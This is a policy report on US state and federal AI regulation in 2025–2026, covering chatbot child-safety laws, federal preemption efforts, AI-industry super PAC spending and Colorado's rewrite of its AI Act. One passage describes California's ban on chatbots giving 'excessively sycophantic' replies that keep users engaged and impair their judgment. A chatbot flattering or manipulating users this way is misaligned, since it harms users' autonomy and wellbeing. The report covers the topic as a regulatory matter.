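Connecticut's CART Act has the strictest test. Companies can't offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Lamont signed the act even though its test is very close to the one Newsom vetoed in AB 1064. If companies stop offering chatbots to Connecticut teenagers after the law takes effect in 2027, Newsom's fear that such a test would cut minors off will look well founded.

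Colorado's HB 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires "technically feasible measures" against explicit sexual content for minors and "reasonable measures" against replies that simulate emotional dependence. It also restricts chatbots from passing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers. The act didn't require the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to write rules, but he proposed some in August 2026 to clarify the quoted phrases. Under the proposal, he would consider whether a company had tested its safeguards, monitored them, fixed problems and kept records.

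Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked that companies' duties begin at least twelve months after the rules are final, instead of on January 1, 2027. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw reasonably replied that the promise doesn't bind anyone. Courts and regulators elsewhere may borrow Colorado's rules, since most of the other states use similar phrases without explaining them.

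### Objections, and what courts have decided so far

Industry groups mostly asked California to wait. In a joint letter on SB 1119, they praised the bill's general approach but urged legislators to learn from SB 243 first, saying that SB 243 would take effect only in July 2027. That was misleading, because most of SB 243's duties already applied and only the annual reports start then. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, described the dates correctly. Like opponents of Illinois's audits, it warned that there were too few qualified auditors, and it added that large companies would outbid small ones for them.

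The cost argument is fair, since audit fees won't shrink in proportion to a start-up's revenue. But Senate staff described a market of several leading companies and "thousands of knockoffs", so exempting small firms would have left many of the products children use outside the law. The June text also delayed the audits, giving the attorney general until January 2028 to write the rules for them and companies another 180 days to comply.

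Digital-rights groups concentrated on a different bill, AB 1709, which bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features to users under 16. EFF asked Newsom to veto it. The group argued that the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a ban and cut young people off from essential information (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Newsom signed it on September 10 along with SB 1119. EFF isn't among the groups with registered positions on SB 1119 in June, although Oakland Privacy, a local group, wanted amendments.

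Privacy groups generally object that a company can't treat children differently without checking everyone's age. SB 1119 partly addresses this by relying on a signal that a 2025 California law requires operating systems to provide, which gives the chatbot company a user's age bracket but not their identity. The narrower rule on telling parents also means that fewer of a teenager's private conversations will reach their parents.

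Staff of both judiciary committees thought the required notices would survive a First Amendment challenge because they state plain facts and protect children. Their analyses did not cover the limits on what a chatbot may say to a child, which a company would probably contest first. The June bill banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning flattery that keeps users engaged and is likely to impair their autonomy or judgment. Engineers could easily disagree about which replies that covers.

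No court appears to have ruled on a companion-chatbot law yet. The closest California case is NetChoice's challenge to a 2022 law on the design of online services for children. Senate staff wrote that courts had blocked parts of that law, partly for vagueness, but that the federal appeals court had rejected a challenge to the whole law that argued it restricted the content of speech. Assembly staff wrote that the state lost on that argument in the same 2026 ruling. The Senate account is more specific, and if it is right, companies will do better challenging the vague terms in SB 1119 than challenging all of it.

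A federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media in June 2026. The technology blog of Masnick and Gellis derided the ruling as a victory for moral panic. NetChoice later sued New York over mental health warning labels on social media, and a court has blocked a similar Colorado law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Notices that a chatbot isn't human should be easier to defend than those labels, because they state a fact companies can't dispute, whereas companies do dispute that social media harms mental health.

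## Federal pressure and election money, 2025 to 2026

A company that loses in a state legislature can still ask the federal government to override the state's law. By the spring of 2025 technology companies had lost few of these fights, since governors had vetoed broad bills in California and Virginia. But Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of other pending state bills at nearly 1,000. Congress could have blocked the Colorado law and the pending bills with a single act.

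### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, and the House passed it in May 2025. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes. But their provisions have to affect federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws doesn't obviously do. That is probably why the Senate version of June 5 tied the ban to $500 million in new money for broadband.

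The ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it.

Opponents of the ban included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. They would have disagreed about what an AI law should require, but the ban threatened the power of all of them to write or enforce one. A few Republican senators objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights (The Markup, 2025). Child-safety groups and the AFL-CIO also opposed it.

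Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mattered most. She argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy, and her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, offered her a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. She accepted, then backed out during the all-night session on the budget bill. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. It passed 99–1 on July 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

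That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban's supporters had little reason to cast a losing vote for an unpopular measure. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote killed this ban, but the companies and the White House kept pushing for preemption.

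### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order claims that state laws create fifty different sets of rules, that they push companies to build "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some reach beyond the state's own borders. It names only Colorado's AI Act as an example. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directs federal officials to use lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements against the states.

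| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sue states over their AI laws | A new Justice Department task force | Set up by January 10, 2026 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 |
| Deny listed states their leftover broadband money | Commerce Department | Notice by March 11, 2026 |
| Study whether other grants can carry similar conditions | All agencies | None |
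| Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 |
| Recommend a federal law | White House advisers | None |

The broadband condition covers only the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. For other grants, the order suggests that a state could keep its AI law if it promised not to enforce it while receiving the money.

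The order exempts child safety, data-center infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI, but only in the section on the law that advisers were to recommend to Congress. It doesn't bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one. Legislators generally treated bills on children's use of chatbots as safe from federal action anyway, and so far they have been right. The child-safety plans in Utah's HB 286 didn't protect it, because it also regulated frontier models.

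The task force had filed no cases of its own by September 2026, although the Justice Department had joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The order suggests two main legal arguments. One is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, which became harder to argue in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from pigs raised in other states. The other is that existing federal rules override the state laws, but there are few federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with.

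Both the broadband condition and the communications commission's proceeding depend on the Commerce Department's list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year published on November 29, counts the order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main federal attempts to override state laws, but not a Commerce list. The threat could still work without a list, because legislators who don't know which laws will count as "onerous" have a reason to avoid any that might. The White House sent its memo against Utah's bill a month before the list was due.

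On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about companies that make AI systems less accurate. If a lender's software rates one racial group lower on average, a state law may lead the lender to adjust the scores. Under the FTC's theory, the adjustment can make the scores less truthful, and presenting them as accurate would deceive people, which federal law forbids. If a company can't obey both laws, the federal one prevails. In its notice, the FTC used Colorado's act as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

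Colorado had replaced that act almost seven weeks earlier. The privacy group EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to override state law. A policy statement is also only an agency's opinion, which a court can reject. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission would pursue companies that distort results toward undisclosed objectives. A lender that told people about its adjustment might therefore not be deceiving anyone, and could then obey both laws. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

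### From a ceiling to a floor

The White House sent Congress its AI framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection" the same day. Congress has not passed a preemption law since, and the proposals have become steadily less favorable to the companies that wanted preemption.

On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and unions and consumer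 advocates also objected. An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). These groups had rarely worked together on state bills, but each disliked giving up state laws for a federal bill it considered weak.

The same two members then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, though courts would have had to decide whether the ban on "new" obligations applied to laws already passed. States could still have regulated the organizations that use AI, protected minors and set rules for their own purchases.

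Democrats won control of Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan published a revision based on "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. If the federal deadline for reporting an accident were ten days, for example, New York's 72 hours would stand and California's 15 days would not. It would be harder to decide whether a state law that requires audits of a company's own promises is more protective than a federal rule that sets a few duties without audits, and someone would have to make that decision.

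Two other frontier proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, were circulating by early December. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of the three would override stronger state laws. Trump may be unwilling to sign this new version of preemption, because his order calls for a law that forbids conflicting state rules. The old version now lacks the votes in the House.

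### Who paid for the campaigns

Companies and investors also spent money on lawmakers' elections. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. That total includes money both for and against stricter rules.

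| Network | Main donors | Money raised | Whom it backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Think Big and American Mission | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Andreessen Horowitz | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Candidates of both parties who want lighter regulation |
| Public First Action, with three super PACs | Anthropic, $20 million in February 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 | Candidates of both parties who want stronger safeguards |
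| Meta's four state committees | Meta | $65 million in two of them by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the technology industry |

The networks announced the first two totals themselves, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Meta figure comes from AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

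The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed. It copied the approach of a cryptocurrency group that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), its filings show that it gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026 and still had $31.5 million left.

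Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action, which has one super PAC for each party and a third for both (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave to a nonprofit on condition that the money not pay for elections (Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026)). The condition may matter less than it seems to, because a group that can pay its other bills with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

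Meta's committees focus most directly on state law. Meta lists four on its website and says they support state candidates who share its priorities. It created the two largest to counter what it called a flood of burdensome AI bills. One Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including legislative races, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

It's hard to tell what some of this money bought. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint in May alleging that Think Big and American Mission had paid for services through shell companies to hide their spending. By October Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal filings.

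### Bores lost and Wiener won

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first big target, while Public First supported him. Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries in 2026, including $21.3 million, about 42 percent, to support or oppose Bores. On June 23 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember.

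The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the strategy had backfired and that Bores had gained support after the attacks began. Bores lost to Lasher, but he may still have gained support. A fight with OpenAI's president would have helped voters in a crowded race learn an assemblymember's name. Public First was also spending to help him, so the attacks can't account for all of the gain. Lasher may have won for reasons unrelated to AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

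Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Pelosi, who had criticized SB 1047, endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. Wiener won in November (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). His side spent at least $18 million and Chan's $5 million, according to campaign filings (Zhou and Gilman, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026). Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million into supporting him in October (Zhou, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, 2026).

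His victory shows that a legislator can write the country's best-known AI safety bills and still win higher office, but not that the bills won him votes, since he also had more money, more experience and an earlier start than Chan. It takes him out of the California Senate, so the industry will face someone else there.

After Bores lost, Leading the Future became more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. It mostly chose safe seats. Sledge found that contested general-election races had received 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area.

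AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans did badly that year for many reasons.

A widely quoted total overstates the AI industry's defeat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million in one of those races, an Ohio Senate election. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) put cryptocurrency's share of the $250 million at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. White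 also explained that the committees' own win rates mean little because the committees give small sums to candidates who are sure to win and count each one as a success.

On October 1, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told the company's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction". By then OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's audit law and California's chatbot law, while Brockman was the best-known donor to Leading the Future, which opposed strict state rules.

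### Did states hold back?

States did not pass noticeably fewer laws. By Brennen's counts, they passed about two-thirds as many new AI laws in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, before California's governor had signed any of his September bills. Legislators also appear to have introduced more bills than in 2025, though the two years' totals come from different sources.

State laws began to narrow before the federal campaign could have caused the change. By May 2025, the broad bills in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut had failed or shrunk. The U.S. Senate hadn't yet voted on the moratorium, and neither the executive order nor Leading the Future existed. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement three months before the order. At most, federal pressure kept legislators from returning to broad bills in 2026.

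The White House memo against Utah's HB 286 is still the best evidence that federal pressure stopped a state AI bill. In Virginia and Florida, the legislators who blocked AI bills also had other reasons.

Connecticut passed its CART Act and Illinois passed its audit law in the same year. Republican legislators in Utah and Florida had to choose between their governor and President Trump. Democrats elsewhere did not face that conflict, and some could present a new law as resistance to Trump, as Newsom did in September.

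There is much less evidence that election money deterred anyone. Illinois legislators passed their law while Leading the Future was attacking Bores, and California legislators passed their chatbot and workplace bills two months after he lost. Trahan strengthened her bill's protection for state laws after the midterms. The money could still have had effects that are harder to observe. If a legislator decides not to file a bill because of what happened to Bores, there is no vote to count, and legislators who accept weaker wording rarely cite fear of a super PAC.

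Public First Action announced on June 30 that $20 million of its $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days, a period that included Bores's defeat. Its organizers credited a backlash against the attacks on candidates who want AI regulation, an explanation that also helps them raise money. Still, the timing is consistent with their account, so spending against one author of a state law probably helped pay for the defense of others. This fits Pepper Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, since a $21.3 million fight over one House seat draws public attention.

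Meta's spending on state candidates could work differently, by helping elect friendly legislators rather than frightening legislators into agreement. Texas will be an early test when its legislature meets in January 2027. Data center regulation is expected to be a central issue, and Meta owns several data centers in the state.

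## How Colorado replaced its AI Act, 2024 to 2026

In his December 2025 order, President Trump named one state law, Colorado's AI Act, as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. Colorado's own leaders had already promised "a process to revise the new law" before it took effect in February 2026 (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). Governor Jared Polis made the promise on June 13, 2024, less than four weeks after signing the Act, in a letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had written it.

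The three signers wanted to limit the Act to the riskiest systems and aim it at developers, sparing smaller companies that use AI inside software they have bought. The attorney general would investigate problems after the fact, and companies would no longer have to disclose risks in advance. Rejected applicants would lose the right to appeal to the company but could complain to the attorney general. The signers also said they were open to a delay.

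The letter didn't change the Act's text, but it probably weakened the Act immediately. A company has little reason to spend money complying with a law that the governor, the enforcer and the sponsor all expect to change, and good reason to keep lobbying. The letter also gave the industry a starting point for bargaining. That December, Champoux (2024), a lawyer for the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, opened his slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, with the letter. He asked for its version of the appeal, an end to companies' duty to report themselves, and a right to cure, which legislators had removed from the 2024 bill before passing it.

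### Nine months of talks

Champoux was addressing a task force that legislators had created alongside the Act. Its 26 members included four legislators, lobbyists for the three business groups, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and several professors. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and posted its presentations and meeting summaries online.

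In its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force sorted the proposed changes by how close its members were to agreeing. It found "apparent consensus" on a handful of minor fixes, which it didn't describe, and "firm disagreement" on the definition of covered software, the duty of care, the exemption for small firms, the right to cure, trade secrets, the right to appeal, and the start date. The second group included nearly all the clauses that would have cost companies money or helped applicants challenge them.

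Rodriguez still introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have exempted deployers with fewer than 100 employees from much of the Act, up from 50, and postponed the most expensive duties until 2027. It would also have narrowed the right to appeal and ended the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* (2025).

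Business groups opposed the bill or asked for more concessions. It allowed only seven days to correct a violation. TechNet also wanted it to exempt decisions that a human reviews, which would have restored the loophole CDT warned about in 2024, that a manager could rubber-stamp a score. The Colorado Bankers Association had a stronger objection. The bill exempted fraud-detection software, but not when the software denied someone a service, so a bank might have had to send a notice every time it declined a suspicious card payment.

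At the May 5 hearing, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, said labor and consumer groups had given the industry "90% of what they wanted". Rodriguez asked Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The committee then killed the bill 5–2 at Rodriguez's request. Minutes earlier, members had voted 3–4 against a Republican amendment to delay the Act until January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318*, 2025).

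Later that day Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver, a US senator and two members of Congress, all Democrats, asked legislators for the same delay the committee had just rejected. It was too late for the Senate to act. The next night House Democrats tried to add a delay to an unrelated consumer-protection bill. The Act's House sponsor, Brianna Titone, stopped them with a filibuster, and the standoff nearly ended the session a day early with more than a dozen bills unfinished, according to Colorado Politics (2025).

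Businesses disagreed among themselves, which was part of the difficulty. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews (2025, *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*) that the spring bill failed partly because developers and deployers couldn't agree on who should be responsible for a model after its release. Loren Furman, the Colorado Chamber's president, said of her members that "not everyone agrees". CDT, Consumer Reports, the AFL-CIO and the legal group Towards Justice accused technology companies and venture capital firms of bad faith, of changing their demands while lobbying Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that hoped for a federal ban on such laws had little to gain from settling in Denver that spring.

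### The Sunday deal

The special session that opened on August 21, 2025, was mainly meant to close a budget gap of more than $750 million, but Polis also put the Act on its agenda. Rodriguez had wanted to wait for the 2026 session. Legislators filed four bills on AI. One would have repealed the Act, and a Senate committee rejected it 2–3 (Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025)). Another would have limited the Act to employment and public safety. The industry favored the third, HB 1008, a bipartisan bill that originally would have replaced most of the Act with light disclosure rules. On the second day, a House committee amended it to only delay the Act until October 2026 (Wilson's *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* (2025)).

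Rodriguez's own bill, SB 4 (the AI Sunshine Act), would have replaced the AI Act's heaviest paperwork with an explanation to each person rejected with the help of software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) shows how much the supporters had changed since 2024, when only one of 17 witnesses at the House hearing spoke in favor of the AI Act.

| Position on SB 4, August 21, 2025 | Witnesses | Among them |
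|---|---|---|
| Support | 26 | AFL-CIO, AARP, ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports, disability groups |
| Amend | 14 | Colorado Chamber, TechNet, Colorado Technology Association, school executives, two state agencies |
| Oppose | 3 | NetChoice, Taxpayers Protection Alliance, Colorado Independent AI Coalition |
| Neutral | 2 | Colorado Bankers Association, Common Sense Institute |

The committee passed the bill 4–3. Over the weekend Rodriguez gave up a requirement that companies tell a rejected person which 20 personal characteristics had counted most. Instead, companies would provide a general description on request. By Sunday night leading Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of a deal. The deal fell apart on Monday morning, mainly over who would pay when software discriminated.

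Rodriguez told the Senate that "business, consumer protection advocates, labor and educators came together" and that large technology companies had refused because of the liability, according to Colorado Capitol News Alliance's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). He didn't name any businesses. That same day, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025) urged members to fight the bill, so the state's largest business lobby wasn't part of any deal by then. An official from the governor's technology office had also warned that shared liability could expose the state when a vendor misused a system. Technology companies probably did the most to kill the deal, but others also objected.

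### What joint liability would have cost

From the start, SB 4 had made developers and deployers share liability, but it protected a developer that had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and couldn't have foreseen it. Rodriguez's Sunday amendment removed that protection. A developer would share liability if the deployer had used the system for its advertised purpose, if the deployer had used it in a way the developer could reasonably anticipate, or if the deployer's own data and judgment hadn't materially altered the output (The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025)). Rodriguez added the amendment to the bill, then withdrew it the same night to keep negotiating.

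Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. That party can then sue the others for their shares. The Sunday amendment included this right, called contribution.

Suppose a restaurant chain uses screening software that unlawfully rejects older applicants, and the applicants win $1 million. The court finds the chain 95 percent at fault, because it ignored the developer's instructions about checking results, and the developer 5 percent. If each is liable only for its own share, the chain owes $950,000 and the developer $50,000. How much the applicants collect then depends on whether the chain can pay.

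| | Chain can pay in full | Chain has only $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate liability: applicants receive | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Separate liability: developer ends up paying | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint liability: applicants receive | $1 million | $1 million |
| Joint liability: developer ends up paying | $50,000 | $800,000 |

If both companies are solvent, the rule changes only who has to collect from whom. If the chain becomes insolvent, joint liability moves the loss from the applicants to the developer. The Chamber used the same 5 percent in its alert, correctly warning that a business barely at fault could have to pay all the damages. But it left out the right of contribution, which makes that outcome much less likely when the other company has money. The Chamber was also right that the rule could hurt deployers, since a restaurant that was 5 percent at fault could owe everything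 if the start-up that sold the software went bankrupt.

Rodriguez argued that deployers can't see inside what they buy, so people would sue an employer for bias that came from the developer's system. Adams Price, the technology association's chairman, replied in committee, "Someone should have liability. I don't think both should have liability." He said a developer has no relationship with the applicant and can't see how the customer uses the system. That objection is fair for software that customers reconfigure heavily, but weaker for software they run exactly as sold, which is what Rodriguez had asked about. A vendor with 500 customers would also, in effect, have insured the weakest ones, and would presumably have charged all of them for it.

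Rodriguez complained that the industry "would rather return to SB24-205", the law it had spent a year calling unworkable, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). This made sense if companies never expected that law to take effect. SB 4 would have given them rules they might actually have had to follow, including liability, while keeping the old Act gave them another chance to bargain.

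### Four more months

Without the votes to pass the deal, Rodriguez cut SB 4 down to a delay of the AI Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 32–2. Titone took her name off the bill in protest, saying she wouldn't support "kicking the can down the road". Groups representing school boards and school executives welcomed the delay because schools couldn't afford to comply by February, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* (2025).

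Observers disagreed about who had won. Simon (2025) told business lawyers in *Colorado's AI Act* that the industry's army of lobbyists had won only a four-month delay, that every duty in the law was intact, and that the law "refuses to be moved". *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro 2025) argued that the delay gave the industry another session in which to weaken or repeal the law. Oduro, who had testified for SB 4 on behalf of Data & Society, turned out to be right. Simon was correct that the duties were intact, but they had not yet taken effect, and keeping them depended on legislators' votes.

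### A working group behind closed doors

After the special session, Polis appointed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal representatives on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation. Its members included Furman and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a patients' advocacy group. The group negotiated for about six months, in meetings that weren't fully public, and released a draft in March 2026.

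The earlier task force had heard from much the same interests in public and settled almost nothing. Closed meetings make compromise easier because lobbyists can offer concessions without their members reading about them the next day, but outsiders cannot tell who conceded what, or why. The governor who chose this group had objected to the Act's central duty on the day he signed it.

The June deadline was also firm this time, and Rodriguez, who was term-limited, had one session left to protect any of his work. Trump's order had put Colorado's broadband money in doubt. Consumer groups had reason to think that Polis would veto any strong bill. In the same session he vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of surveillance data to set prices and wages, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the legislature's staff (Vivek, 2026).

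### xAI sues, and the state agrees to wait

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the Act. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers abandon "objective truth-seeking" for the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the Act regulated business in other states, was too vague, and violated equal protection by exempting uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

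The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that a company held responsible for unequal results would adjust its software by race or sex to even them out, so the law would itself cause discrimination. The department did not use either of the main theories in Trump's order, interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules. One reason may be that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The judge let the department in on that ground the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*.

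On April 24 xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines and proposed a temporary halt to enforcement. The Justice Department filed a revised joint version that day, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27. In his *Minute Order* (2026), Chung gave reasons such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and he didn't consider whether the Act was constitutional. xAI had asked for an injunction in its complaint but hadn't yet filed the motion for a preliminary injunction that would have put that question to the court. The court record therefore supports MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026), which described a deal that a judge had approved, over NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), which described a judge stopping the state.

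So Weiser agreed not to enforce the law, and a judge made the agreement binding. It matters to other states that no court has found anything wrong with Colorado's Act. In xAI's challenge to a California law on disclosing training data, a federal judge had refused at an early stage to block the law (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Weiser gave up little by waiting, since legislators were about to replace the Act, as he had wanted.

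Weiser did make concessions in the order's wording. The order covers the old Act and any replacement passed in the 2026 session. He may not open an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The ban protects every company in the state, not just xAI.

The lawsuit also doesn't explain what was in the new bill, because the working group had published its draft in March, before xAI sued. The suit may have helped persuade legislators to accept the draft quickly, but the one important change they made afterwards went against the industry.

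### What the new law keeps

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 in early May, less than two weeks before the session ended. The bill was nearly identical to the March draft except for the right to cure. The draft had allowed up to 90 days to cure, and the right had no end date. Rodriguez called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card," cut the period to 60 days and set the right to expire in 2030 (Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026)).

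The House passed the bill 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, compared with 41–22 and 28–7 for the 2024 Act. Polis signed it on May 14. Most of the new law's terms described below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |
| Software covered | Helps make a decision and could change the result | More than a minor factor, and affects the result |
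| Duty to guard against discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Notice after an unfavorable decision | Explanation | Explanation within 30 days, including the software's role |
| Appeals | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |
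| Liability | No rule for dividing it between companies | Divided by fault when someone sues for discrimination |
| Right to cure | None | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The new law is weaker mainly because it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination. The 2024 Act would have required a landlord to study whether its screening software treated groups unequally. Under the new law, the landlord has to tell a rejected applicant that software contributed to the decision, correct wrong data about her and, within reason, have a person review the decision. She may learn enough to suspect discrimination, but she will see only her own case, and discrimination by software usually shows up only when many cases are compared.

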